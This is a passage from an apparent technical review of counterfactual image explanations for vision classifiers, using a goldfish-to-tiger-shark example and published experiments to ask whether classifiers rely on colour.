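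5. Continue with the remaining images until none are left or the list of attributes is long enough.

The result is a series of images, each differing from the original in one attribute. *Explaining in Style* gives the hypothetical example that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%. These images come much closer than a heat map to separating features that share the same pixels, because a generator with one number for colour and another for shape could change either alone. But a generator can only do this for attributes it has learned to control separately.

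Another drawback, according to Augustin and colleagues, is that the method needs a new generator for every classifier. They also object that StylEx's demonstrations involve a few similar classes, such as species of birds. Many of ImageNet's classes, by contrast, have few attributes in common.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a new image by removing a little at a time. In DVCE, their own method, Augustin and colleagues use the classifier to influence each of these steps. The program adds noise to the original photograph, but only half as much as the full process would, so that much of the original remains. At every step the diffusion model estimates what the clean image would look like, and the program calculates the classifier's gradient for this estimate. It then shifts the next, slightly less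 noisy image by an amount proportional to

0.1 × (direction that raises the new label's score) − 0.15 × (direction that increases the distance from the original)

The program scales both directions to the same length before combining them. This let the researchers use the same two numbers for different images and classifiers, whereas an earlier method needed adjusting for each image.

For standard classifiers this was still not enough. When the researchers tried to turn a ladybird into a weevil using a standard vision transformer, the weevil score reached 0.99 but the picture hardly changed. The gradient had again led to something like an adversarial perturbation. To prevent this, they added the gradient of a robust classifier, adjusted to lie within a fixed angle of the standard classifier's gradient. As long as that angle is below 90 degrees, a small step in the adjusted direction still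 raises the standard classifier's score. With this addition, the weevil score again reached 0.99, and the insect now looked like a weevil.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) presents another method, ACE. It attacks the classifier with ordinary gradient steps, but a diffusion model processes the image before the classifier receives it, removing much of the faint noise. Afterwards, ACE restores all but the most changed pixels to their original state.

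*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses guided diffusion for a wider range of objectives derived from classifiers. Besides making counterfactual images, it can look for images on which two classifiers disagree or that strongly activate one unit inside a network.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation such methods need. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses existing large generators, which avoids training one for each collection of images. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the amount of noise fixed while they refine the image, and stop as soon as the new label's probability reaches a set threshold. They report about three times the speed of the strongest recent competitor, altering 1,000 faces in a little over six minutes.

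### Confining the change to one region

Even a realistic counterfactual image can be hard to interpret if too much in it has changed. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a jay that an existing method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, a kind of songbird. The method changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. A viewer who expects the head to matter will notice the change there and may take it for the cause of the new label.

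Their solution is to choose a region R in advance and forbid changes anywhere else. If R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and x* is the original photograph, the condition is

(1 − R) × x = (1 − R) × x*

which requires every pixel outside the region to keep its value. A model trained to fill in missing parts of photographs then repaints the region while the classifier's gradient steers it towards the new label. As in DVCE, the classifier receives an estimate of the finished picture, because its gradient is unreliable on noisy images. The program can also start from a partly noisy version of the original region instead of an empty one, which preserves more of what was there.

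A user can draw the region by hand or let the program select it. The program calculates a heat map of importance, divides the image into squares, adds up the importance in each and keeps enough of the highest-ranking squares to cover, for example, 5% of the image. In a photograph of a squirrel, it selected the head.

The results of Clark and colleagues suggest that a heat map may select an area because it is conspicuous. That would waste effort, but a successful result would still be valid, because if the classifier's answer changes when only the head has changed, the new head was enough to change it. Sobieski and colleagues claim that we can then attribute the new answer to the head "with certainty". However, that certainty is only about the region. If the program made the head both greyer and longer, we can't tell from the region alone which change mattered.

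### One black box explaining another

Teare objects to GANs and diffusion models mainly because they are black boxes themselves. He argues that anyone who uses one to explain a classifier can't tell how much of the picture comes from the classifier and how much from the generator. If his own shark example had used a generator trained on ordinary photographs, in which sharks are grey, the generator would probably have produced a grey shark even if the classifier gave exactly the same scores to a gold one. The grey would then have looked like evidence that the classifier relied on colour.

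*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) presents a way to make counterfactual medical images with a generator and no classifier. The method takes one set of images from healthy people and one from patients, separates what the two sets have in common from what is distinctive of each, and exchanges only the distinctive part. The aim is to avoid the biases of classifiers. But a convincing change from healthy to diseased therefore need not contain any information about a classifier, so realism alone does not show that an explanation of a classifier is correct.

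*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* reports signs of the problem in existing methods. After a GAN altered a varied set of scans, the results looked far more alike than the originals. The GAN had apparently learned a single change that worked on nearly every scan. A diffusion model sometimes replaced a patch of skin with what looked like a different sample.

Designers of generator-based methods have tried to limit the generator's influence on the image. Augustin and colleagues use a diffusion model that has no information about classes, so that everything typical of a weevil should come from the classifier. The precaution is reasonable, but a model that has learned from photographs of weevils may still add typical weevil features to a vague insect shape. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) raises the further concern that DVCE's visible features may come from the added robust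 classifier and not from the one under study. StylEx instead includes the classifier in the generator's training, which makes the generator more likely to be able to show what the classifier uses. In *Looking in the Mirror* (2025), Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues work directly with the classifier's internal features, which they argue are neglected by methods with extra encoders and generators.

Even if this objection holds, the classifier did change its answer, because it labelled the finished image itself. It is less certain which of the visible changes were responsible, but one can investigate this by undoing them one at a time. If the classifier still answers "tiger shark" after someone restores the gold colour, the grey was not necessary.

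### What a good counterfactual must satisfy

Bender and colleagues reply to the objection by changing the standard. They argue that researchers have paid too much attention to realistic pictures and small changes, when the purpose is to find out how a classifier works. A poor picture that correctly reveals a feature is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. They propose three requirements:

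- *Fidelity* means that the change should be plausible and should correspond to a strong, general tendency of the classifier. A weakness that appears only in one narrow spot is not enough.
- *Understandability* means that few meaningful features should change. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a clear change to the mouth is better than a faint change to many unrelated pixels, even if the faint change is smaller.
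- *Sufficiency* means that there should be several different counterfactuals when several features matter. If the first removes a person's bow tie, the program locks the bow tie and has to find something else for the second.

The last requirement would be useful for the goldfish. Teare could have locked the face and checked whether the colour changed instead.

The SCE method uses a diffusion model and undoes unneeded changes at every step. It also trains a copy of the classifier whose scores vary more smoothly. SCE follows the copy's gradient, which is less likely than the original's to lead to an adversarial perturbation, and checks the original classifier's answer as it goes.

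To measure fidelity, the researchers trained another copy of each classifier and counted how often a successful change also worked on the copy. The table shows two tests with a ResNet-18 that labels faces as smiling or not. For the second test, they had added a mark like a copyright tag to the training images, mostly in one class, so that the classifier could use it as a shortcut. DiME and FastDiME are other diffusion methods. DiME denoises the image fully at each step, while FastDiME uses a quick estimate.

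| Method | Ordinary faces: answer changed | Also worked on the copy | Faces with tag: answer changed | Also worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99% | 98% | 34% | 56% |
| DiME | 100% | 91% | 88.5% | 12% |
| FastDiME | 100% | 78% | 57.5% | 15% |
| SCE | 81% | 93% | 94% | 100% |

With ordinary faces, the older methods changed the answer more often than SCE did. With the tag, DiME changed the answer for 88.5% of the faces, but only about one in eight of these changes also worked on the copy. Most of the others probably exploited quirks of one set of weights. So a high flip rate (the share of images for which a method changes the answer) is weak evidence that a method reveals what a classifier has learned. The comparison may favour SCE somewhat, because its search already uses one copy of the classifier and the test uses another.

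The researchers also tested how much each part of SCE contributes, using simple images of a square on a plain background. The full method changed the classifier's answer every time, and 96% of the changes also worked on the copy. Without the diffusion model, these figures fell to 48.5% and 41%. Without the smooth copy, the method changed the answer for only 2% of the images. The diffusion model therefore helps to avoid adversarial perturbations, but the smooth copy matters too.

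### Working without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* removes the generator altogether. It begins with scans that the classifier labels as diseased. For each of them, a program covers different parts of the scan and records which parts can disappear without changing the answer. It narrows the scan down in this way to a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label "diseased". The method then alters a scan with the label "healthy" as follows:

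1. Find the diseased scan that is closest to it.
2. List the values of the pixels that were enough for the diseased label.
3. Mark a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the position of the abnormality in the diseased one.
4. Move each value inside the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the answer stays the same, take larger steps, and if these fail too, use a larger rectangle.
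6. When the answer changes, smooth the edges of the altered area.

The process is not random, and every new value can be traced to a real scan. A doctor can also position the rectangle to test one part of the anatomy.

The researchers tried the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. It changed the answer for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs while staying within set distances from the originals. Within these distances, it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin photographs, the GAN and the diffusion model succeeded more often, but mostly by altering the image a lot.

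The method needs a varied collection of diseased scans, because it can only borrow values that occur in one of them. It also doesn't try to make the altered area look like real disease. The researchers defend this by arguing that if a small patch changes the answer to "tumour" when no doctor would call it one, an audit should find that fault. But the method has little protection against changes that work only because of some peculiarity of the classifier, and Bender and colleagues treat such changes as a failure of fidelity. The method also borrows pixel values without their arrangement, so the altered patch shows where the scan had to change and how bright it had to become, but much less about outline or texture. The researchers have not yet tested whether doctors find such images useful.

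## If colour stays the same in a counterfactual, does the classifier ignore colour?

The goldfish stayed gold while the program raised its tiger shark score, so Teare concluded that his classifier was colour-blind. His conclusion assumes that the program would have changed the colour if colour had affected the score. That assumption can be wrong even for a very simple classifier.

### A toy example

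Suppose that the tiger shark score depends on only two features:

score = 4 × shape + 1 × colour

A higher value for shape means a more shark-like outline, and a higher value for colour means a greyer body. For one goldfish photograph, the score has to rise by 2 before the answer becomes "tiger shark". A program looks for the smallest change that achieves this.

The result depends on how the program measures the size of a change. If it adds up the absolute changes, a unit of shape adds as much to the total as a unit of colour but raises the score four times as much, so the program changes only the shape. If it adds up the squares of the changes, small changes add very little (the square of 0.1 is 0.01), so changing both features gives a slightly smaller total than changing shape alone. The total is smallest when the changes are in proportion to the weights, with shape changing four times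 as much as colour.

| Measure of size | Change in shape | Change in colour | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.5 | 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Sum of squares | 8/17 (0.47) | 2/17 (0.12) | 1.88 + 0.12 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, and it uses colour. Changing the colour alone by 1 raises the score by 1, which is enough to change the answer for every image that needs a smaller rise. Someone who saw only the first result might still call the classifier colour-blind. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, describes the same general pattern, in which penalties on absolute changes, unlike penalties on squared changes, tend to leave many features untouched.

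The result also depends on the units. If a unit of colour counted less than a quarter as much as a unit of shape, the program in the first row would change only the colour. When a program measures distance in pixel values, recolouring a large object counts as a large change. Turning an orange pixel (240, 150, 30) into a grey one (140, 140, 140) changes its three numbers by 220 in total, so recolouring a body of 30,000 such pixels comes to 6.6 million. Repainting the snout in the earlier example came to 1.5 million. A program could therefore repaint the snout instead, even if turning the body grey would raise the score considerably.

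Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found similar effects in a real classifier. They limited the distance between the original and the altered image, and measured it as

(sum of |change in each number|^p)^(1/p)

with p set to 1, 1.5 or 2. They used a classifier that resists adversarial perturbations and a photograph of a dung beetle that it had labelled wrongly. To reach the correct label with p = 1, the program gave a few pixels extreme, unnatural colours. With p = 2 it altered the background, and with p = 1.5 it mostly altered the beetle.

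Boreiko and colleagues prefer p = 1.5, partly because of a survey in which 18 machine-learning researchers judged images for 94 such changes. On average, they found 38.2% of the images realistic for p = 1.5, 33.8% for p = 2 and 23.5% for p = 1. These ratings support choosing p = 1.5 for realism, but they don't show that the classifier relies on the beetle more than on the background.

### Other reasons why colour may not change

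Colour can affect one label's score without affecting another's. Suppose the goldfish score is 5 for a gold fish and 2 for a grey one, while the tiger shark score is 1 for both. A program that only raises the tiger shark score will add shark-like features until that score passes 5. It will leave the fish gold because changing the colour doesn't raise the tiger shark score, even though making the fish grey would lower the goldfish score to 2.

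This may well apply to Teare's experiment. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguish raising a label's raw score from raising its probability, which the classifier calculates from all the labels' scores. A program can often raise the probability most easily by making the other labels unlikely, and they found that raising the raw score gave better-looking images. Teare says only that he optimised the image "to maximize a class", which could mean either. If he used the raw score, the gold colour may have stayed because it had little effect on the shark score, however much it raised the goldfish score.

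Olah and colleagues also show that a program with a fixed objective can take very different steps depending on how it measures distance. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues prefer to adjust the image in coordinates that account for this. Brightness varies more than hue in ordinary photographs, so a program using these coordinates should change brightness more readily than hue. Teare doesn't say which coordinates he used.

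The program may also stop before a colour change becomes visible. In the earlier gradient-step example, the orange pixel lost 2 units of red and gained 3 of blue. After 20 steps, its red, green and blue values would be 200, 150 and 90, which is still a dull orange. If changes elsewhere had altered the label by then, the fish's colour would look unchanged even though every step had made it greyer. A strict limit on distance can have the same effect. Boreiko and colleagues note that some images need a larger limit because their colour or shape has to change a lot. When they tried to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat within their usual limits, none of the three measures gave a meaningful image.

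Smoothing can also suppress a change. Olah and colleagues point out that blurring removes genuine edges along with noise. It might therefore prevent fine stripes from forming, but not a change of colour across the whole body, as explained earlier.

Another possibility is that the probability was already close to its maximum. With two labels, the usual formula is

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−lead))

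where the lead is the amount by which one label's score exceeds the other's. If the lead is 0, raising it by 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%. If the lead is already 5, the same rise moves it from 99.3% to 99.8%. Once a shark-like face had produced a large lead, a program that followed the probability would gain almost nothing by greying the body.

Finally, several features may each be enough on their own, which philosophers call overdetermination. A shark-like face and a grey body, for example, might each be enough for the answer "tiger shark". The program has to produce only one of them, so if it produces the face, the body can stay gold.

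### The goldfish that hardly changed

For example, Teare compared classifiers in a talk published by AI Accelerator Institute. When the goldfish hardly changed with Inception v3, he blamed the network's branching design and did not conclude that the network ignores faces, fins, markings and colour.

Teare gives no scores, so there are at least two possibilities: the search may have failed, leaving the tiger shark score low, or it may have succeeded through an adversarial perturbation. Boreiko and colleagues show the second outcome with a standard ResNet-50, which gave the new label with high confidence although no visible feature of the new class had appeared. In either case, the unchanged appearance of the fish would not show what the network relies on.

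*Feature Accentuation* (2024) suggests another explanation. Its method, like Teare's, starts from a photograph and raises a chosen score without a generator. It also penalises distance from the original, measured by the activity of one of the network's early layers. If the penalty is too strong, the image doesn't visibly change. In tests of a wide range of penalties on 50 photographs, the right strength differed considerably between two networks, InceptionV1 and VGG11, but much less between photographs. A setting that worked on Teare's first classifier could therefore have been wrong for Inception v3. The method also produced clear changes with InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Inception v3 that also has parallel branches, so branching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

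The researchers then replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, a few layers at a time. As more layers became random, the penalty tended to dominate, until the image stopped changing. An unchanged image can therefore come from a network that has lost most of what it learned. They also note that an image won't change if it already shows the target feature as strongly as possible.

Teare's explanation for the gold colour also needs a comparison he doesn't report. VGG16 gave results much like EfficientNet-B1's, but he doesn't say whether VGG16's developers had used colour jitter. If they hadn't, and the fish stayed gold with VGG16 too, something other than colour jitter must have kept it gold.

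### When the colour does change

The opposite mistake is to assume that a classifier relies on every feature that changes in a counterfactual. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns against ranking features by how often they change. Unless the method keeps the number of changes small, the count includes features that the model doesn't use.

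Generators make this more likely because they learn which features occur together. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) gives the example of adding a moustache to a photograph of a woman. The generator might fail to add it, or might alter other features linked to women so that the moustache fits. If a classifier's answer then changed, someone could wrongly attribute the change to the moustache. A grey shark generated from Teare's goldfish would be misleading in the same way.

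A generator can also prevent a change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an attempt to add beards to women in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where that combination is rare. The paper's method left the faces largely unchanged, while an older method forced the change. The researchers regard this as a strength because the images stay consistent with the data. But for someone studying a classifier, it means that a feature may have stayed the same because the alternative was rare in the generator's training images.

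Researchers can measure how much a generator mixes features. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) changed one facial attribute at a time in 1,000 images and used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to score what else had changed. The attributes stayed reasonably separate. However, CLIP also learned from ordinary photographs, so it may share some of the generator's associations.

### Changing only the colour

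*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) distinguishes sufficient features from necessary ones, which helps clarify what the goldfish experiment tested. To test whether a feature is sufficient for an answer, one holds it fixed, varies everything else, and checks whether the answer can change. To test whether it is necessary, one varies only that feature and records how often the answer changes. If the gold fish really received the label "tiger shark", gold was not sufficient to keep the label "goldfish". Teare did not test whether gold was necessary.

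A single-feature test does this directly. It starts with many photographs that the classifier labels correctly as goldfish. A program recolours each fish, leaving its outline, markings and background alone, and the classifier scores both versions. The effect of a hue h is

effect(h) = average over images of (score of original − score of version recoloured to h)

The average change in score can hide effects that cancel out. If recolouring lowers the score by 3 in half the images and raises it by 3 in the other half, the average change is zero, but the average absolute change is 3. It's also better to record raw scores along with answers and probabilities, because a probability near 100% may hardly move when the score falls.

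Testing one hue is not enough, since a score may fall for green and recover for red. Colours with the same total intensity can also differ in perceived brightness. The orange and blue pixels in the first table of the report both have a total intensity of 420, but the standard weights for perceived brightness (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue) give 163 for the orange pixel and 124 for the blue one. A classifier that responded only to brightness could therefore appear to respond to hue. Repeating the test with both total intensity and perceived brightness matched would help to rule this out.

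Judging whether colour has a large effect requires comparing it with the effect of changing something else, such as the markings or the outline, by a similar amount. Colour and shape have no common unit, so researchers can match the changes either by pixel distance or by how noticeable they are to people. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds under both measures.

Even this test can miss overdetermination. Suppose that gold colour and a goldfish outline each add 6 to the goldfish label's lead over the tiger shark label, which would otherwise be −3. The formula above then gives these probabilities for "goldfish":

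| | Goldfish outline | Outline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 99.99% | 95% |
| Grey | 95% | 5% |

Greying a goldfish changes the classifier's answer when the outline has been removed, but barely lowers the predicted probability of goldfish when the fish is otherwise normal. A test on intact images alone would therefore make the classifier seem almost colour-blind. A thorough test also changes colour in images where another important feature is missing.

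### Gradual edits of fur and background

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), developed a more detailed version of the single-feature test. An image-editing model receives a photograph and an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". By increasing the strength of the instruction in small steps, they produce a series of images that runs from light fur to dark. They run the classifier on each image and calculate

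property score = average over the steps of |rate of change in the output|

A property score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Using a whole series of images helps when the effect is not steady. In their example, a classifier that estimates age might give an older age as brown hair turns grey, then a younger one as it turns platinum blonde. Comparing only the first and last images could miss this.

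Random fluctuations can also produce a high property score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the property score for the true order is unusual.

To test the method on classifiers whose reliance on fur colour they could predict, the researchers trained three convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. They trained one on animals with all kinds of fur, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. In an image of a light-furred dog, they then darkened the fur and, separately, the background.

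| Training images | Property score: fur | Answer changed | Property score: background | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of fur | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

Fur affected all three networks far more than the background did, and only the two with biased training changed their answers. All six effects passed the shuffling test, including one of only 0.00006, so a statistically reliable effect may still be unimportant.

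The table also shows the limits of a single image. The first network's property score for fur is almost as high as the others', although its answer never changed. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in their test set, the average scores separated the networks much more clearly: 0.0015 for the first, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

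They also used the property score and six heat-map methods to predict whether editing the fur would change a network's answer. For the two networks with biased training, the property score was right for 84% and 82% of the images, and the heat maps for 57% to 68%. The property score has an advantage here because it comes from the network's outputs during the same edit. For the network with unbiased training, all the methods were right for about 85% of the images.

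The editing model was not always reliable. The appendix to the paper's 2025 preprint describes one background edit that left the background almost unchanged and altered the animal, and another that replaced the animal. Penzel and Denzler checked a set of ten cat and ten dog photographs by eye to make sure the fur edits mainly affected the fur. For the backgrounds, they switched to a simple program that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges of the picture. Even then, the network with unbiased training labelled some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the program had also affected the animals.

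The researchers applied the same approach to skin photographs and networks that distinguish harmless moles from melanoma. Some collections contain coloured patches next to harmless moles, which networks can learn to use as a shortcut. When the researchers gradually added such patches to ten melanoma photographs, the average property score was 0.0053 for a ResNet-18 trained on images with this bias and 0.0006 for one trained without patches. The biased network's prediction changed from melanoma to harmless. However, a patch also has a shape and a position, so the test measures reliance on patches, not on colour alone.

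A network's reliance on a feature can also change during training. The researchers edited a CelebA photograph of a young person to make the hair grey, and after each round of training they measured how the edit affected networks that classified people as young or not. In two versions of the DenseNet-121 network, the effect rose and fell repeatedly, even late in training, although both labelled the original photograph correctly after every round. A conclusion about colour may therefore not hold for the same network after further training.

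The main limitation in applying the cat and dog experiment to the goldfish is that it compared dark fur with light fur. A black-and-white photograph preserves that difference, so a classifier that ignored hue could give the same results. To test hue, the edits would have to change orange to green or blue without changing brightness.

### Is a blue goldfish simply too strange?

Even a well-controlled change of hue can be hard to interpret. If a goldfish is recoloured blue, its goldfish score might fall because the classifier treats gold as a sign of a goldfish, or because few photographs show blue goldfish and the image is unlike anything in the training set. By the definition used here, the classifier relies on colour in both cases, since its score changes when only the colour changes. But it has learned what colour goldfish usually are only in the first case.

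The objection affects only tests in which the scores change. If the scores stay the same across many hues, the strangeness of the images can't explain the result, and may even make it more convincing. The objection is also weaker for a classifier trained with strong colour jitter, like the one Teare describes, because blue and green goldfish would have been common in its training.

When the scores do change, the cause may be the colour itself or the strangeness of the altered image. To tell which, researchers can use colours that real goldfish have, such as white and black, or shift the hue only slightly, which keeps the image close to ordinary photographs. They can also make an equally unusual change that leaves the hue alone, and check whether it lowers the score as much. Another test is to see which labels gain. The classifier is probably using colour as evidence if greying a goldfish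 specifically raises the scores of grey fish, but strangeness is the more likely cause if the probability spreads over unrelated labels.

The cat and dog experiment contains a particularly good control. Darkening the same dog changed one network's answer from dog to cat and another's from cat to dog, and each change matched the fur colours in that network's training images. The strangeness of the edited image alone would not explain these opposite effects.

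The table lists the main possible observations in such experiments, with the conclusion that each supports.

| Observation | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The label changes and the colour does not | This search could reach the new label without changing the colour |
| The image hardly changes at all | Nothing about colour; the search may have failed or found an adversarial perturbation |
| A generator changes the colour along with other features | Colour may matter, or the generator may have carried it along |
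| Only hue changes, and scores stay the same across many images and hues | Little reliance on hue in those images, though another feature may be enough by itself |
| Only hue changes, and scores fall more than after equally strange changes to other features | Reliance on hue |
| Scores fall about equally after any strange change | Sensitivity to unfamiliar images, with no special role for hue |

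## How much do classifiers depend on colour when it is tested directly?

Teare did not test colour on its own, but other researchers have altered the colours of whole collections of photographs and counted how many of a classifier's answers stayed correct. Some removed the colour, some replaced it with a wrong one, and others shifted every hue by the same amount. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and better networks have since replaced the ones they used, so their figures are out of date. The experiments are still relevant to the goldfish because three of them included VGG16, one of the networks Teare tried.

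### Photographs without colour

Classifiers take three numbers per pixel, so researchers usually test them on grey photographs by entering each pixel's brightness three times. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) did this in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, using photographs from 16 everyday categories. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three people. The people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and then clicked on a category. Without colour, accuracy fell by an average of 4.81% for the networks and 1.88% for the people. The fall was statistically significant for every network but not, on average, for the people. Three people are too few for a precise comparison, especially as some coped with grey photographs better than others.

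Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, found a much larger effect in VGG-M, another network trained on ImageNet. VGG-M's first answer was wrong for 27.50% of the photographs in colour and 51.12% of the same photographs in grey. The correct label was missing from its top five answers for 10.14% of the photographs in colour and 26.37% in grey. The researchers used this result to argue against a common belief in computer vision that colour is dispensable.

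The two results probably differ mainly because of the labels. VGG-M had to choose among 1,000 labels, including many dog breeds, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used one label for all dogs. Suppose that removing colour makes a network mistake 18 of every 100 dogs for another breed and 2 for a cat. That adds 20 errors if each breed has its own label, but only 2 if all dogs share one. A network also has fewer features besides colour for telling breeds apart, since two breeds may have almost the same outline and differ mostly in their coats.

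How much accuracy a classifier loses without colour also depends on the network. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested a ResNet-34 on the same 1,000 labels, and it correctly classified 73.90% of ImageNet's test photographs in colour and 62.45% in grey. VGG-M had nearly the same accuracy in colour, 72.50%, but lost about twice as much in grey. The comparison is rough because Rafegas and colleagues used only a subset of the photographs and the two networks were trained differently.

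### Exchanging red, green and blue

An average over 1,000 labels can hide large differences between them. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) examined VGG16 class by class. They first used a program that removes as much of a photograph as possible while the network still gives the same label. It can remove a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, so what is left also indicates which colours mattered. What was left of school buses was mostly yellow, while what was left of minivans was mostly edges, often without the colour of the car.

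The researchers treated this as a first indication and then changed the colours directly by rearranging the red, green and blue values of every pixel in two ways. An orange pixel with the values 240, 150 and 30 becomes violet (150, 30, 240) in one version and green (30, 240, 150) in the other. Outlines and markings stay in place. The table shows the share of correctly labelled photographs that kept their label, averaged over the two versions.

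| Class | Photographs | Kept the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish hunting dog) | 31 | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 1.43% |
| Goldfinch | 48 | 3.12% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.33% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.33% |
| Tractor | 37 | 95.95% |
| Weimaraner (a grey hunting dog) | 44 | 96.59% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

For 80 of the 1,000 classes, VGG16 lost at least three-quarters of its correct answers. Of the 19 classes that Wagner and colleagues list as the worst affected, ten are dog breeds, seven are foods, such as pizza and French loaf, and the other two are goldfinch and rapeseed, a crop with bright yellow flowers. School buses and minivans are both boxy vehicles, but colour is more useful for predicting the label "school bus", because nearly all school buses in the United States are yellow, while minivans come in many colours.

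Some of the differences in the table come from the test itself. A grey pixel has three equal colour values, so exchanging them changes nothing. Zebras and Weimaraners therefore look almost the same afterwards, and their high figures are weak evidence of how the network would respond to a green zebra. Of the 19 least affected classes, only five are animals. Four of these are usually black, white or grey, and the fifth is a chameleon. The tractor is better evidence of low reliance on colour, because tractors are often painted bright red or green.

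The exchange can also alter perceived brightness. By the standard weights, the orange pixel has a brightness of 163, its violet version 90 and its green version 167. But brightness is unlikely to explain the result for oranges, because VGG16 misclassified nearly all of them in both versions.

VGG16's reliance on colour ranges from very high for oranges to very low for tractors, so a single label such as "colour-blind" doesn't suit it. A statement about reliance on colour needs to name both the class and the network, because another network could have a different pattern across the same classes.

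The fish presumably stayed gold in Teare's result with VGG16 too. If he used the usual ImageNet weights, that network depends on colour for many classes. Goldfish is in neither of the published lists, so VGG16 may depend on colour less for goldfish than for oranges. Even so, the unchanged gold is poor evidence that a network ignores colour in general.

### A lemon painted orange

*Experiment 1. Summary*, an undated page on a personal website, describes an informal experiment in which the author recoloured a photograph of a lemon to look orange and gave it to a network trained on ImageNet. The network labelled it an orange only about 10% of the time. The author concluded that the network did not depend heavily on colour in a case where many people would. This is some evidence against what the result for oranges might suggest, that VGG16 labels anything orange and roughly round as an orange.

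The page doesn't name the network or explain what the 10% refers to. A trained network normally gives the same image the same scores every time, so the figure may be the probability of the label "orange", or the share of slightly different copies that were labelled "orange". One lemon is also very little evidence.

Still, the two results are compatible. Taking the right colour away from oranges, as Wagner and colleagues did, tests whether it is necessary for the label, while adding it to a lemon tests whether it is sufficient. An invented example shows how both results could come from one classifier. Suppose that orange colour and the form of an orange (its outline and skin) each add 6 to the lead of the label "orange", which would otherwise be −9. The usual formula for two labels then gives these probabilities for "orange":

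| | Form of an orange | Form of a lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Orange colour | 95% | 5% |
| Another colour | 5% | 0.01% |

Here neither colour nor outline is enough alone, whereas either was enough for the goldfish in the previous section. Someone who tested only oranges would therefore conclude that colour decides the answer, or that it hardly matters if they tested only lemons. The two real experiments suggest this explanation but do not establish it, because they may have used different networks. Giving both kinds of altered photograph to the same network would show whether the explanation is correct.

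### Wrong colours and different kinds of training

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, compared normal photographs with grey ones and with ones whose colour values they had swapped, turning red strawberries blue, for example. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, separately on several image collections. The table shows its accuracy when training started from random weights and used only normal colours.

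| Collection | Labels | Normal | Grey | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday things) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Species of bird | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |

The network for flowers was the most accurate in normal colours, yet it misclassified most flowers in grey. Petal colour must have been such a good predictor that the network learned little that would work without it. Accuracy generally fell less for collections with fewer labels, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of labels may matter. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of the kind of label, because the collections with few labels also tend to contain things that differ more in shape.

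In every row, wrong colours caused more errors than no colour. One explanation is that a wrong colour acts as evidence for another label, while grey only removes evidence for the correct one. But exchanging the colours also changed the photographs more than removing them did. For STL-10, the researchers measured a shift in the distribution of intensities of 0.06 for grey and 0.10 for wrong colours. Some of the extra errors may therefore have occurred because the images were less familiar to the network.

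How the networks were trained made a large difference. The next table shows results for the bird and flower networks when training started from ImageNet weights, and when the researchers also added colour jitter or random swaps of the colour values. After training with the swaps, they finished by training the network on normal photographs.

| Training | Birds: normal | Birds: grey | Birds: wrong colours | Flowers: normal | Flowers: grey | Flowers: wrong colours |
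|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| From ImageNet weights | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
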